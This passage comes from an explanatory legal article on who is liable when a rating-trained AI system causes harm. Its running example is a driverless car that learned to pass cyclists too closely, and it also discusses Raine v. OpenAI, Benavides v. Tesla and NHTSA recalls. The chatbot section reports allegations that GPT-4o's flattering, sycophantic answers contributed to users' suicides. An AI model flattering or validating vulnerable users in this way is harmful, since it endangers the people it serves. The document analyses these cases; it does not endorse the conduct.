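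A manufacturing claim is also harder to prove in practice, because the cyclist has to connect the bad ratings to the close pass, which may require the developer's data and repeated retraining. A design claim requires proof only that the car passes too closely and that this caused the injury, plus whatever the state requires about alternative designs. Most cyclists would do better to make the design claim their main one and add the manufacturing claim if the records show that raters ignored the guideline.

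### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions nationally. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, the federal government and the states sue developers in federal court for defective design, among other failures.

The RISE Act, a bill introduced by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would move partly in the opposite direction. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, if the developers published specified information about their models. It would not protect the maker of a driverless car that hits a cyclist, because no such professional is involved.

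Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027. The AI LEAD Act would matter most to people harmed by chatbots, who would no longer have to argue that software is a product. They would still have to prove that a behaviour learned from ratings was a defect and that it caused their injury.

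## Whether the developer, the labelling firm or the raters were negligent

A negligence claim concerns conduct, so the cyclist has to show a careless act or omission, but not that the driving system is a product or that its design was defective. In the California social media case of March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent even though the court had dismissed the product claims. US courts ask whether the defendant owed the cyclist a duty of care and breached it, whether the breach caused the injury, and whether that kind of injury was foreseeable.

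Training a model on ratings involves many human choices that could be examined for negligence. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, points out that people choose an AI system's data, design, training and tests. But Tschider thinks US law leaves people injured by unsafe AI with few remedies, partly because negligence is hard to prove and companies limit their liability by contract.

### A duty to someone who never bought the car

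The developer's duty to the cyclist is the easiest element to establish. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel collapsed and threw Donald MacPherson out of his car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and it had no contract with MacPherson because it had sold the car through a dealer. New York's highest court held that Buick still owed him a duty and should have put the wheel through "ordinary and simple tests".

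Courts later extended this duty to bystanders, which covers the cyclist. The reasoning about the wheel also applies to ratings. A developer that buys them from a labelling firm can't just blame the firm for a habit that a simple test of the finished car would have revealed.

Chatbot developers have more room than driverless car developers to dispute that they owed a duty of care, because another person's decision may come between the chatbot and the victim, whereas a driverless car hits a bicycle directly. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University planned and had no duty to warn anyone. US courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime.

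Courts also limit who can sue over indirect losses. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence claims over social media's effects on children, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. An injured cyclist would not face this limit, but an employer who went a month without the cyclist's work might.

### What the developer may have done carelessly

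Each decision behind the close pass could be a breach, but they differ in what the cyclist would have to prove about cause.

| Possible breach | What the cyclist would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Recruiting only motorists as raters | Other raters would have scored close passes lower, and the car would have learned to leave more room |
| Deducting only 2 points for a near miss | A larger deduction would have changed the car's driving |
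| Averaging away raters' disagreement | Another method would have rejected the close passes, and the car would have learned from that |
| Not testing the passing distance | The test would have revealed the habit, and a reasonable developer would have corrected it |
| Releasing the car despite a warning | A reasonable developer would have delayed the release or changed the car |

The cyclist would probably need retrained models to prove a claim about the raters, the guideline or the averaging. A claim about testing or release would not require them, because the cyclist can take the trained car as it is and show that someone should have measured its behaviour. If the company replied that it would have released the car whatever the test showed, it would be admitting to another careless decision.

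The training records are still useful evidence of what the developer knew. If two of three raters marked a pass as unsafe or unlawful, the developer had a warning in its own database, even with an average score of 8.67. An email from a test driver would be stronger evidence, because someone probably read it.

Harm is normally foreseeable if a reasonable company would have foreseen its general kind, even without foreseeing how the car would acquire the habit. A car hitting a bicycle is an obvious kind of harm. By 2026 the developer should also have known that training on ratings can have side effects, given the published research and OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update. A bizarre habit with no apparent connection to safety would be much harder to call foreseeable.

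### Can "the raters preferred it" be a defence?

A developer might argue that it followed normal industry practice by training on ratings and releasing the car with the best score. The leading US case on such arguments is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges met a gale off New Jersey in March 1928, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices, and that courts must have the final say on what care requires.

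So following industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but does not prove it. Like the radio, a measurement of the gap between a car and a dummy cyclist is cheap, available and aimed at a known danger. A developer that skipped it could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors had skipped it too.

The raters' preferences are weaker evidence than an industry custom. Tug owners at least risked their own boats and cargo contracts when they decided which equipment to buy, whereas raters risk nothing when they judge a pass on a screen. The guideline also already sets how many points they should deduct for a near miss.

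Reliance on experts is a better comparison for the developer. A company that gives a qualified engineer the relevant facts and follows the engineer's advice has often acted reasonably, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The developer could rely on raters in a similar way if they knew about cycling safety, could see the clearance in metres and had to say whether the pass was safe. If 55 of 60 such raters had approved the pass, a jury might reasonably give that some weight. It should give little weight to raters who judged the overall quality of a path from flat video, because nobody asked them whether the pass was safe.

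Where the law requires a gap of three feet or 1.5 metres when passing, a closer pass is unlawful even if many good raters liked it.

### What a missing test is worth

The Learned Hand formula was originally a test for negligence. Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under the formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm times the resulting loss (B < P × L).

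Suppose that a targeted test of the car's behaviour around cyclists costs $200,000, and that without it there is a 2% chance of a $30 million loss. All the figures here are illustrative. The expected loss is

0.02 × $30,000,000 = $600,000

which is three times the cost of the test. Skipping it would be careless on these figures, and would remain so unless the probability fell below $200,000 / $30,000,000, or about 0.67%.

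This calculation slightly favours the cyclist because it assumes that the test always catches the habit and leaves out the cost of correcting it. If the test would catch the habit 80% of the time, testing and correction together save $480,000 rather than $600,000. The developer pays for a correction only if the test finds the habit. With a 20% chance that the car has the habit and a $500,000 correction, that adds 0.2 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $80,000, to the expected cost. The total burden is then $280,000, still well below the saving.

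The 2% figure is much harder to justify. It combines the chance that training produced the habit with the chance that the habit causes a loss of this size before anyone stops it. Before testing, the developer has little basis for estimating either.

| Chance that the car has the habit | Chance that the habit causes the loss | P | Expected loss | Is it more than $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | $30,000 | No |
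| 20% | 10% | 2% | $600,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | $3,000,000 | Yes |

An expert for either side could defend a row that suits their client. The developer's record doesn't help much either. If it had released 50 earlier versions without such a loss, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the probability at 3/50, or 6%, and the expected loss at up to $1.8 million. The developer would need about 450 such releases to show that the probability was below 0.67%. Even then, the record would be relevant only if the new version resembled the old ones, and Nautiyal's experiments found that identical training settings can produce quite different behaviour.

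This uncertainty is a reason to run the test. Like a tug's radio in a storm, the test can protect against harm, but it also shows the developer how likely the harm is. After a few hundred measured passes, the developer no longer has to guess the chance that the car has the habit. Spending $200,000 on the test is sensible when guesses range from 5% to 50% and the possible loss is $30 million.

The same reasoning does not justify testing for every conceivable habit. A thousand such tests would cost $200 million, and most would be for problems that nobody had reason to expect. Juries may also overestimate a risk after seeing the person it injured, so a developer that decides against a test should record its estimate of the risk and its reasons before release.

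A developer that ran every reasonable test was not negligent, even if the car still injures a cyclist. The cyclist then has to rely on strict liability or bear the loss. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to other people. Negligence is adequate in most cases of the close pass, because a developer taking reasonable care would have found the habit.

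### The labelling firm's duty to strangers

A labelling firm's contract is with the developer, and the cyclist has probably never heard of it. Many US courts nevertheless follow section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers people who provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do it carelessly, they can be liable to an injured stranger when:

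- their carelessness increased the risk
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed the stranger
- the harm happened because someone relied on their work.

The firm's duty may therefore depend on what it agreed to do. If the developer hired it to identify unsafe passes and used its ratings instead of a safety test, the cyclist has a reasonable argument that the firm owed them a duty. If the developer wanted to know which paths looked natural and promised to test safety itself, that argument is weak. A sensible labelling firm would put that promise in the contract.

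Following the developer's guideline is usually a good defence to a negligence claim. US courts generally do not treat a supplier as negligent for working to a customer's specification unless the specification is obviously dangerous. A deduction of 2 points for a near miss might look odd to the firm, but it doesn't know how the developer will combine the scores, how heavily they will count or what other tests the car must pass. Similar reasoning protects suppliers of sound components that someone else integrates badly, though ratings may not be components.

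The firm would clearly have failed to take proper care if it had paid raters so little per path that they rushed, knew that most had stopped reading the guideline, and told the developer that its checks were fine. The cyclist would still need to show that honest ratings would have led to a wider pass, so suing the firm makes sense mainly when the developer is insolvent or there is evidence in the developer's records that the ratings were the cause. The developer's failure to test would not necessarily excuse the firm, because an injury can have more than one negligent cause.

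#### Employees and contractors

An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work but usually not for an independent contractor's, though it can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing the contractor or checking the work. Many labelling firms treat their raters as freelancers. In injury cases, courts decide whether a worker is an employee mainly by looking at how much control the company has over the work. A detailed guideline, compulsory training and software that times each answer all suggest that a rater is an employee, whatever the contract calls them.

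In California, former raters sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly classified them as contractors. Those claims concern pay, and a ruling for the workers would not automatically make the companies liable for injuries, because California uses a stricter test of contractor status for wages than for accidents.

#### What contracts can shift

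The developer and the firm can agree on which of them bears a loss, but their agreement does not bind the cyclist. They can do this through an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Contracts often cap indemnities, for example at the fees paid. Under that cap, if the firm was paid $400,000 and its careless ratings contributed to a $5 million award against the developer, the developer could recover at most $400,000 from the firm and would bear the other $4.6 million.

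Tschider argues that such terms distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause. The terms can give a labelling firm less reason to check its raters. They weaken the cyclist's claim less, because the cyclist signed nothing. But if a taxi passenger or chatbot user has accepted a company's terms, those terms may limit their claim.

### Why a single rater is rarely a provable cause

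Suppose the developer has 1,000 comparisons between a tight pass and a wide one, and raters chose the tight pass in 600. One careless rater made 40 of the 1,000 comparisons and chose the tight pass every time. Without that rater, the tight pass's share would fall from 60% to 58.3% (560 of 960). Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, its reward advantage would fall from ln(600/400), about 0.405, to ln(560/400), about 0.336.

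If the car had no preference before training and the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour was 0.1, it would choose the tight pass 98% of the time with the rater's answers and 97% without them. At a penalty of 1, the figures would be 60% and 58%. In either case, the cyclist could not show that the injury would probably have been avoided without this rater's answers. This rater supplied 4% of all the comparisons, and most raters supply a far smaller share.

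Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, several people's contributions to a harm can each count as a cause, even when none was necessary alone, if together they were enough to produce it. Without this rule, each of a hundred careless raters could avoid liability by blaming the others. But section 36 excludes trivial contributions, and one person's scores among thousands would usually be trivial. The rule is more useful against a labelling firm, which is responsible for the whole batch.

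Small datasets are an exception. *DriveCritic*'s lead author labelled all of its test pairs alone, and one person may have scored each scene in Waymo's public dataset. If a developer trained a car on one rater's judgments of cyclists, that rater's scores could plausibly be a cause of how the car passes them. The rater would still be negligent only if scoring a pass that way was careless, and giving an honest opinion under a vague guideline normally isn't.

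Raters also usually can't foresee the harm, because they don't know how much a score will count or whether the developer will use it for training at all. But a rater who deliberately gave high scores to dangerous passes to make the car hit people could be liable for intentional harm. For ordinary mistakes, raters employed in California also have some protection, because their employer must generally cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

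### Passengers and users who click a rating button

A taxi passenger who gives a ride five stars has even less responsibility than a paid rater. The passenger has no guideline, receives no pay and may be rating the music or the temperature. They have no reason to think the rating will teach the car how to pass bicycles. Courts are unlikely to find that passengers owe a duty of care, because it would be unreasonable to expect them to consider the safety of strangers every time they rate a ride. A claimant could also almost never prove that a single rating caused the harm.

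The developer decides whether a passenger's rating becomes part of the training signal. Passengers are poor judges of how closely a car should pass a cyclist, because a close pass saves them time while the cyclist takes the risk and cannot rate the ride. A developer that trained on passengers' ratings without collecting complaints from other road users or measuring clearance would have chosen an obviously biased signal.

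With chatbots, the user who rates the answers can also be the person harmed. A user may give flattering answers a thumbs-up for months and later suffer from believing them. A user who likes an answer has not agreed to all the effects of training on millions of similar clicks, though the developer might call the user's ratings contributory fault.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts are beginning to consider these arguments in chatbot cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, includes claims for negligence as well as strict liability. Its statements about OpenAI's conduct are allegations unless OpenAI has admitted them.

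The complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before Google planned to present a competing model. It also alleges that OpenAI then compressed months of safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If the family can prove this, OpenAI acted like a car company that releases a car despite a test driver's warning.

Another allegation concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Edelson PC cites a later OpenAI document in which the model scored 100% on a test of handling requests for self-harm instructions. The complaint infers that this test used single questions, and gives a score of 73.5% for tests with longer conversations. A court may find this persuasive because users often have long conversations with ChatGPT. But the difference in scores alone does not prove that a reasonable company would have tested longer conversations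 in May 2024.

#### Allegations about user approval

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's sycophancy to win users' trust and keep them talking. Its negligence claims focus on a design that put engagement first, on rushed testing, and on written instructions, including one telling the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. The claims do not mention training on thumbs-up clicks. Because someone wrote the instructions, that part of the case is closer to one about ordinary software than to one about a learned behaviour. The complaint shows that the instructions also told the model to encourage users to seek help.

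OpenAI released the update that added the click-based reward signal on 24 and 25 April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was writing about that update. The quotation shows that the company knew by the end of April how feedback could distort the model, though it is weak evidence of what the company knew while Adam was using GPT-4o.

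A later case fits the dates better. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. It alleges that OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic with an update that April, and that the model remained too agreeable after the company withdrew the update. It also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety for one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4.

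The allegations about updates and testing are not fully consistent. According to the complaint, ChatGPT responded appropriately to Carrier's distress throughout 2024, when GPT-4o was already her default model, and its behaviour worsened after later updates. Longer testing in May 2024 might therefore have missed the problem. The better negligence argument is that OpenAI should have tested each update for this behaviour, especially after publicly acknowledging the danger in April 2025.

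#### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI most directly disputes causation. In a November 2025 filing, it called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. These points could matter a good deal, but they would not settle the case, because a careless act can worsen an existing risk. The family would have to show that, despite the referrals, ChatGPT's other answers were a substantial factor in his death.

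OpenAI also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company cited terms barring teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barring anyone from using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reported. OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weak for a general chatbot, since the company had already written instructions for conversations about suicide. This does not settle whether breaking the terms reduces the company's liability.

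The developer's remaining defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. The defence fits chatbots poorly in any case, because the company's own model writes the answers.

#### What courts had decided by December 2026

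No court had found OpenAI negligent in these cases by early December 2026. The rulings mostly concerned where and how the cases would proceed. The February order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which include *Raine*, made no finding about OpenAI's conduct.

In April the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg thought the suit overlapped too little with related state cases to justify waiting for them. He did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

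Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two from people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The cases may also test whether individuals can be held liable for a release. The defendants in *Raine* include Altman and up to ten unidentified OpenAI employees who allegedly took part in decisions to bypass safety testing. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable in the state's lawsuit. US law generally allows claims against company officers for wrongs they personally took part in, but not merely because of their position.

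### Who has to prove fault in Germany and England

In the United States the injured person normally has to prove negligence. German law eases this burden when the defendant is a manufacturer. In the fowl pest case of 1968, a farmer's chickens died after a vet gave them a vaccine that contained live virus. The Federal Court of Justice held that once the farmer had proved that the vaccine was defective when it left the manufacturer and had caused the loss, the manufacturer had to prove that it was not at fault. The court reasoned that the manufacturer understood its production process and the farmer did not.

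This reasoning suits a car trained on ratings. The cyclist would have to prove that the car already tended to pass cyclists too closely when the developer released it, and that this caused the injury. The developer would then have to show that it had taken reasonable care in choosing its raters, writing its guideline and testing its car.

German law treats employers similarly. If a labelling firm's employee unlawfully harms someone in the course of the work, section 831 of the Civil Code presumes that the firm chose or supervised the employee badly. The firm can avoid liability under that section by proving that it took proper care or that the harm would have happened anyway. The presumption would rarely help the cyclist, who must still show that the rater's scores led to the injury.

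Under English law, the cyclist must prove negligence, but courts can infer it from the facts. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), an appeal from Australia that English courts still follow, a man developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear containing leftover chemicals. The judges inferred that someone in the factory had been careless, though the man could not say who. In *Carroll v Fearon* (1998), about a tyre that failed on a motorway, the Court of Appeal confirmed that a claimant need not identify the individual responsible or the exact careless act.

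An English cyclist therefore would not have to name the engineer or rater behind the close pass. But both of those cases involved manufacturing faults, from which carelessness is fairly easy to infer. A car that drives as its training led it to is closer to a design case, and the cyclist would probably need an expert to explain what a reasonable developer would have tested.

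## Who pays after a road crash

After a crash in Germany, an injured cyclist can collect compensation without proving that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. Motor law makes the car's keeper and insurer pay first. The origin of the car's behaviour matters later, if the insurer tries to recover its money from the developer. Britain has passed a similar law for self-driving cars. In most US states, the cyclist has to show who was at fault.

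### Germany: the keeper and the insurer

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper took every possible care. The keeper is normally whoever runs the car and pays for its upkeep, such as a private owner or a taxi firm. The only exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. Behaviour that the car learned in training does not qualify because it is not an outside event.

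The Federal Court of Justice has accepted claims for accidents without contact when a car's movements contributed to them, though the car's mere presence nearby is not enough. A cyclist who swerved and fell during a close pass therefore has a good claim.

Keepers must carry liability insurance, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. The Act limits the keeper's liability for injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. A cyclist who was partly at fault receives less, as in a product claim. But the cyclist can claim without the rating guideline, the developer's test results or an expert on machine learning.

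#### The technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany amended the Act to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. Each car needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. The keeper must also insure the supervisor, and remains liable for the car as before.

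The supervisor is liable only if at fault. During an ordinary close pass, the car does not request help, so the supervisor has usually done nothing wrong. The supervisor could be at fault if the car had stopped behind a bicycle on a narrow road and the supervisor had approved squeezing past. That approval would be an identifiable person's decision about a particular cyclist, which training on ratings never produces.

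The keeper also has to store driving data from accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and people with a claim can ask for the data they need. The data should establish how close the car came in the cyclist's own accident. They may be less useful for proving a pattern, because a car that has learned to treat 70 centimetres as a normal gap may not record its earlier close passes as near-accidents.

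### How a German insurer recovers its money

Suppose the insurer has paid the cyclist and believes that the car was defective. The keeper and the developer were both liable for the same injury, so section 426 of the Civil Code lets the one who paid claim a share from the other. To that extent, the cyclist's claim against the developer passes to the keeper. Section 86 of the Insurance Contract Act then passes the keeper's rights to the insurer. The insurer can now bring the cyclist's product claim against the developer, but it has to prove the defect, which the cyclist did not have to do to be paid.

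The shares depend mainly on how much each side contributed to the crash. A court could make the developer bear the whole cost, or leave part of it with the keeper because running any car on public roads creates some risk. This route is separate from recourse under the EU directive, which divides the cost among companies that are liable for the product.

Whether the insurer tries to recover its money will often depend on the amount. If a cyclist's broken wrist costs €8,000 and an expert's tests cost €40,000, the insurer will probably absorb the loss. If it has paid 50 such claims involving the same software, it has €400,000 to recover and can spread the cost of one set of tests across all of them. It can also compare how many cyclists made claims before and after a software update, which no single cyclist could do. Insurers may therefore be the first outsiders to notice a learned behaviour.

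When a developer keeps its own fleet of taxis, it is both keeper and manufacturer. Its insurer can't normally recover a covered loss from the manufacturer, because the manufacturer is its own customer. The insurer can raise the premium without proving a defect.

### Britain: the insurer is liable by statute

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is itself liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist has to show that the car caused or partly caused the injury, but not that anyone was at fault. The claim can succeed even if a pothole contributed to the fall. If the cyclist was careless, the compensation goes down.

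The insurer must pay the cyclist even though the car's owner had skipped a safety-critical update. It may then recover the money from the owner if the owner knew, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical.

Under section 5 of the 2018 Act, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist for the accident "is under the same liability" to the insurer once the amount of compensation is settled. The insurer then has two years to sue. To recover from the developer, the insurer would have to prove a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 or carelessness under the law of negligence. The 1987 Act implemented the EU's old product liability rules, so a British insurer cannot rely on the new directive's presumptions about defects.

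#### The authorised self-driving entity

The 2024 Act also makes a company accountable to the state for how the car drives. The government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. A driverless taxi service also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

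The test is about results. A car drives legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, judged as if a human were driving. Under section 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an authorisation has to identify the feature that enables the car to pass the test, but it doesn't have to explain how the feature came to behave as it does. The entity is therefore responsible for a close pass whether an engineer programmed it or raters rewarded it. Whether the pass is illegal is arguable to some extent, because the Highway Code's 1.5-metre passing distance is advice, but a pass at 70 centimetres would be an offence if it amounted to careless driving.

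A person sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and, with some exceptions, commits no offence through the way the car drives. Civil claims go to the insurer under the 2018 Act. The government can also issue a redress notice, which orders the company to put things right for people affected by a breach of its duties. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that this power extends to "inconvenience" and "annoyance". A redress notice might therefore help a cyclist whom the car frightened but did not injure.

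#### Safety information and named individuals

Companies seeking authorisation must give the government safety information, and must keep supplying it after the car is on the road. Falsifying or withholding it is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or 14 years if it leads to a death or serious injury. Managers who agreed to the offence can be guilty, as can the person the company nominated to be responsible for the information.

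This gives a named person a strong reason to pass on a test report showing that the car leaves cyclists only 70 centimetres of space. It works less well when nobody ran the test, because the company then has no result to withhold. It is not an offence to honestly sign an accurate report about a car that later injures someone.

Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the rules against tampering with vehicles began to cover self-driving software on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert also records that most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marks the user-in-charge's protection as "prospective". Limits on calling a car self-driving in advertisements start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons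 & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. In June 2025 the government said it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

The 2018 Act is in force, but it covers only cars that the government has officially classed as self-driving. No car had that status when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. If a trial car without that status injures a cyclist, the cyclist has to prove that someone is liable under ordinary law.

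### The United States: dividing the fault

In most US states an insurer pays an injured cyclist only if its customer was legally responsible. About a dozen states also require insurance that covers some medical bills regardless of fault. California requires ordinary drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance per injured person, though companies that run driverless cars there must show that they can pay $5 million.

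When several people or companies are to blame, the jury usually gives each a percentage. State law determines what the cyclist can collect from each. Under joint liability, any one of them may have to pay the full amount. Under several liability, each owes only its own percentage, so the cyclist loses the share of anyone who can't pay. Many states mix the two rules.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

The first jury verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash shows how much the division matters. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV.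 Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured. Like the cyclist, neither had bought the car or agreed to terms with its maker.

Tesla blamed McGee and asked the court to end the case before trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused. One reason, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including on the road where the crash happened.

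The claimants argued that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features they said the car should have had:

- a location check that stopped drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
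- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the two claimants' losses at $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed 33% of that:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

Under joint liability, Tesla could also have been liable for the other $86.43 million, less whatever McGee had paid. McGee had already settled with the claimants, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, but the jury could still assign him most of the fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

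Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues in its brief that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary buyers did not expect the three features. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

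The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit were based on Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages, it would be $127.7 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. If it were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award could stand. The Chamber uses Tesla's share to calculate its ratio.

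The three design theories concerned people's choices about where drivers could use Autopilot, how it would monitor them and when the car would brake, so the claimants did not have to explain how the system had learned to steer. A cyclist suing over a driverless taxi could also focus on the lack of a rule about passing distance, and there would be no driver to take 67% of the blame. But the developer could try to shift blame to the labelling firm. Florida lets juries assign fault to people and companies that are not being sued, so if a jury assigned the firm 15%, the developer would owe 15% less. A US developer may therefore have a reason to trace a close pass to bad ratings even before the cyclist is paid.

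### Recalls for written and learned behaviour

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a dangerous behaviour before it injures anyone. If a vehicle has a safety defect, its manufacturer must report it and fix it free of charge. A recall doesn't compensate anyone, but it produces a public account of what the car did and when the company knew about it. Courts often don't accept a later repair as proof that the earlier design was defective, so that account may be more useful to a claimant than the repair.

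#### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software with a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions that had to be met. For example, the driver had to have enabled the function, every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and there could be no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

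NHTSA met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its settings. The next day Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, though it knew of no crashes. The fix was an update that switched the function off.

Tesla's engineers had written the conditions under which the car would roll through stop signs, so Tesla could list them exactly and switch the function off to fix it. If the car had instead learned the behaviour by imitating human drivers, there would have been no function to switch off, and Tesla would have needed to retrain the car or add a rule that made it stop.

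#### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

Later versions of Full Self-Driving rely much more on learning. When Tesla introduced version 12, it said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using the software had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, 14 of them about crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars and every version of the software, so some of the reports may involve the older written code.

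NHTSA's main concern was whether the human driver had enough warning and time to intervene, because Tesla sells the system as one that a driver must supervise. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) contains eleven requests for items such as complaints, crash data, warnings, tests, software changes and Tesla's own view of the causes. NHTSA also asks how Tesla signs off a feature as ready to lose its "beta" label.

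In its requests, NHTSA doesn't ask Tesla who rated the driving, what their guideline told them to rate highly or which recordings the car had learned from. Tesla might still have to discuss these details, because the definition of the system includes its data and NHTSA requests documents from every relevant test and analysis. But a company that has not traced a behaviour to the system's training could answer that it doesn't know the cause.

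Even finding the incidents took a long time. Tesla told the regulator that keyword searches returned many irrelevant records, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Staff still had 8,313 records to read by hand, which would take nearly 28 working days at about 300 a day. NHTSA moved several deadlines from 19 January to 23 February 2026, and Electrek reported that the inquiry was still open in March. Before the inquiry opened, Tesla had already acted on the problem at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents had happened. That fix was much narrower than switching off a function everywhere.

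#### Waymo and the school buses

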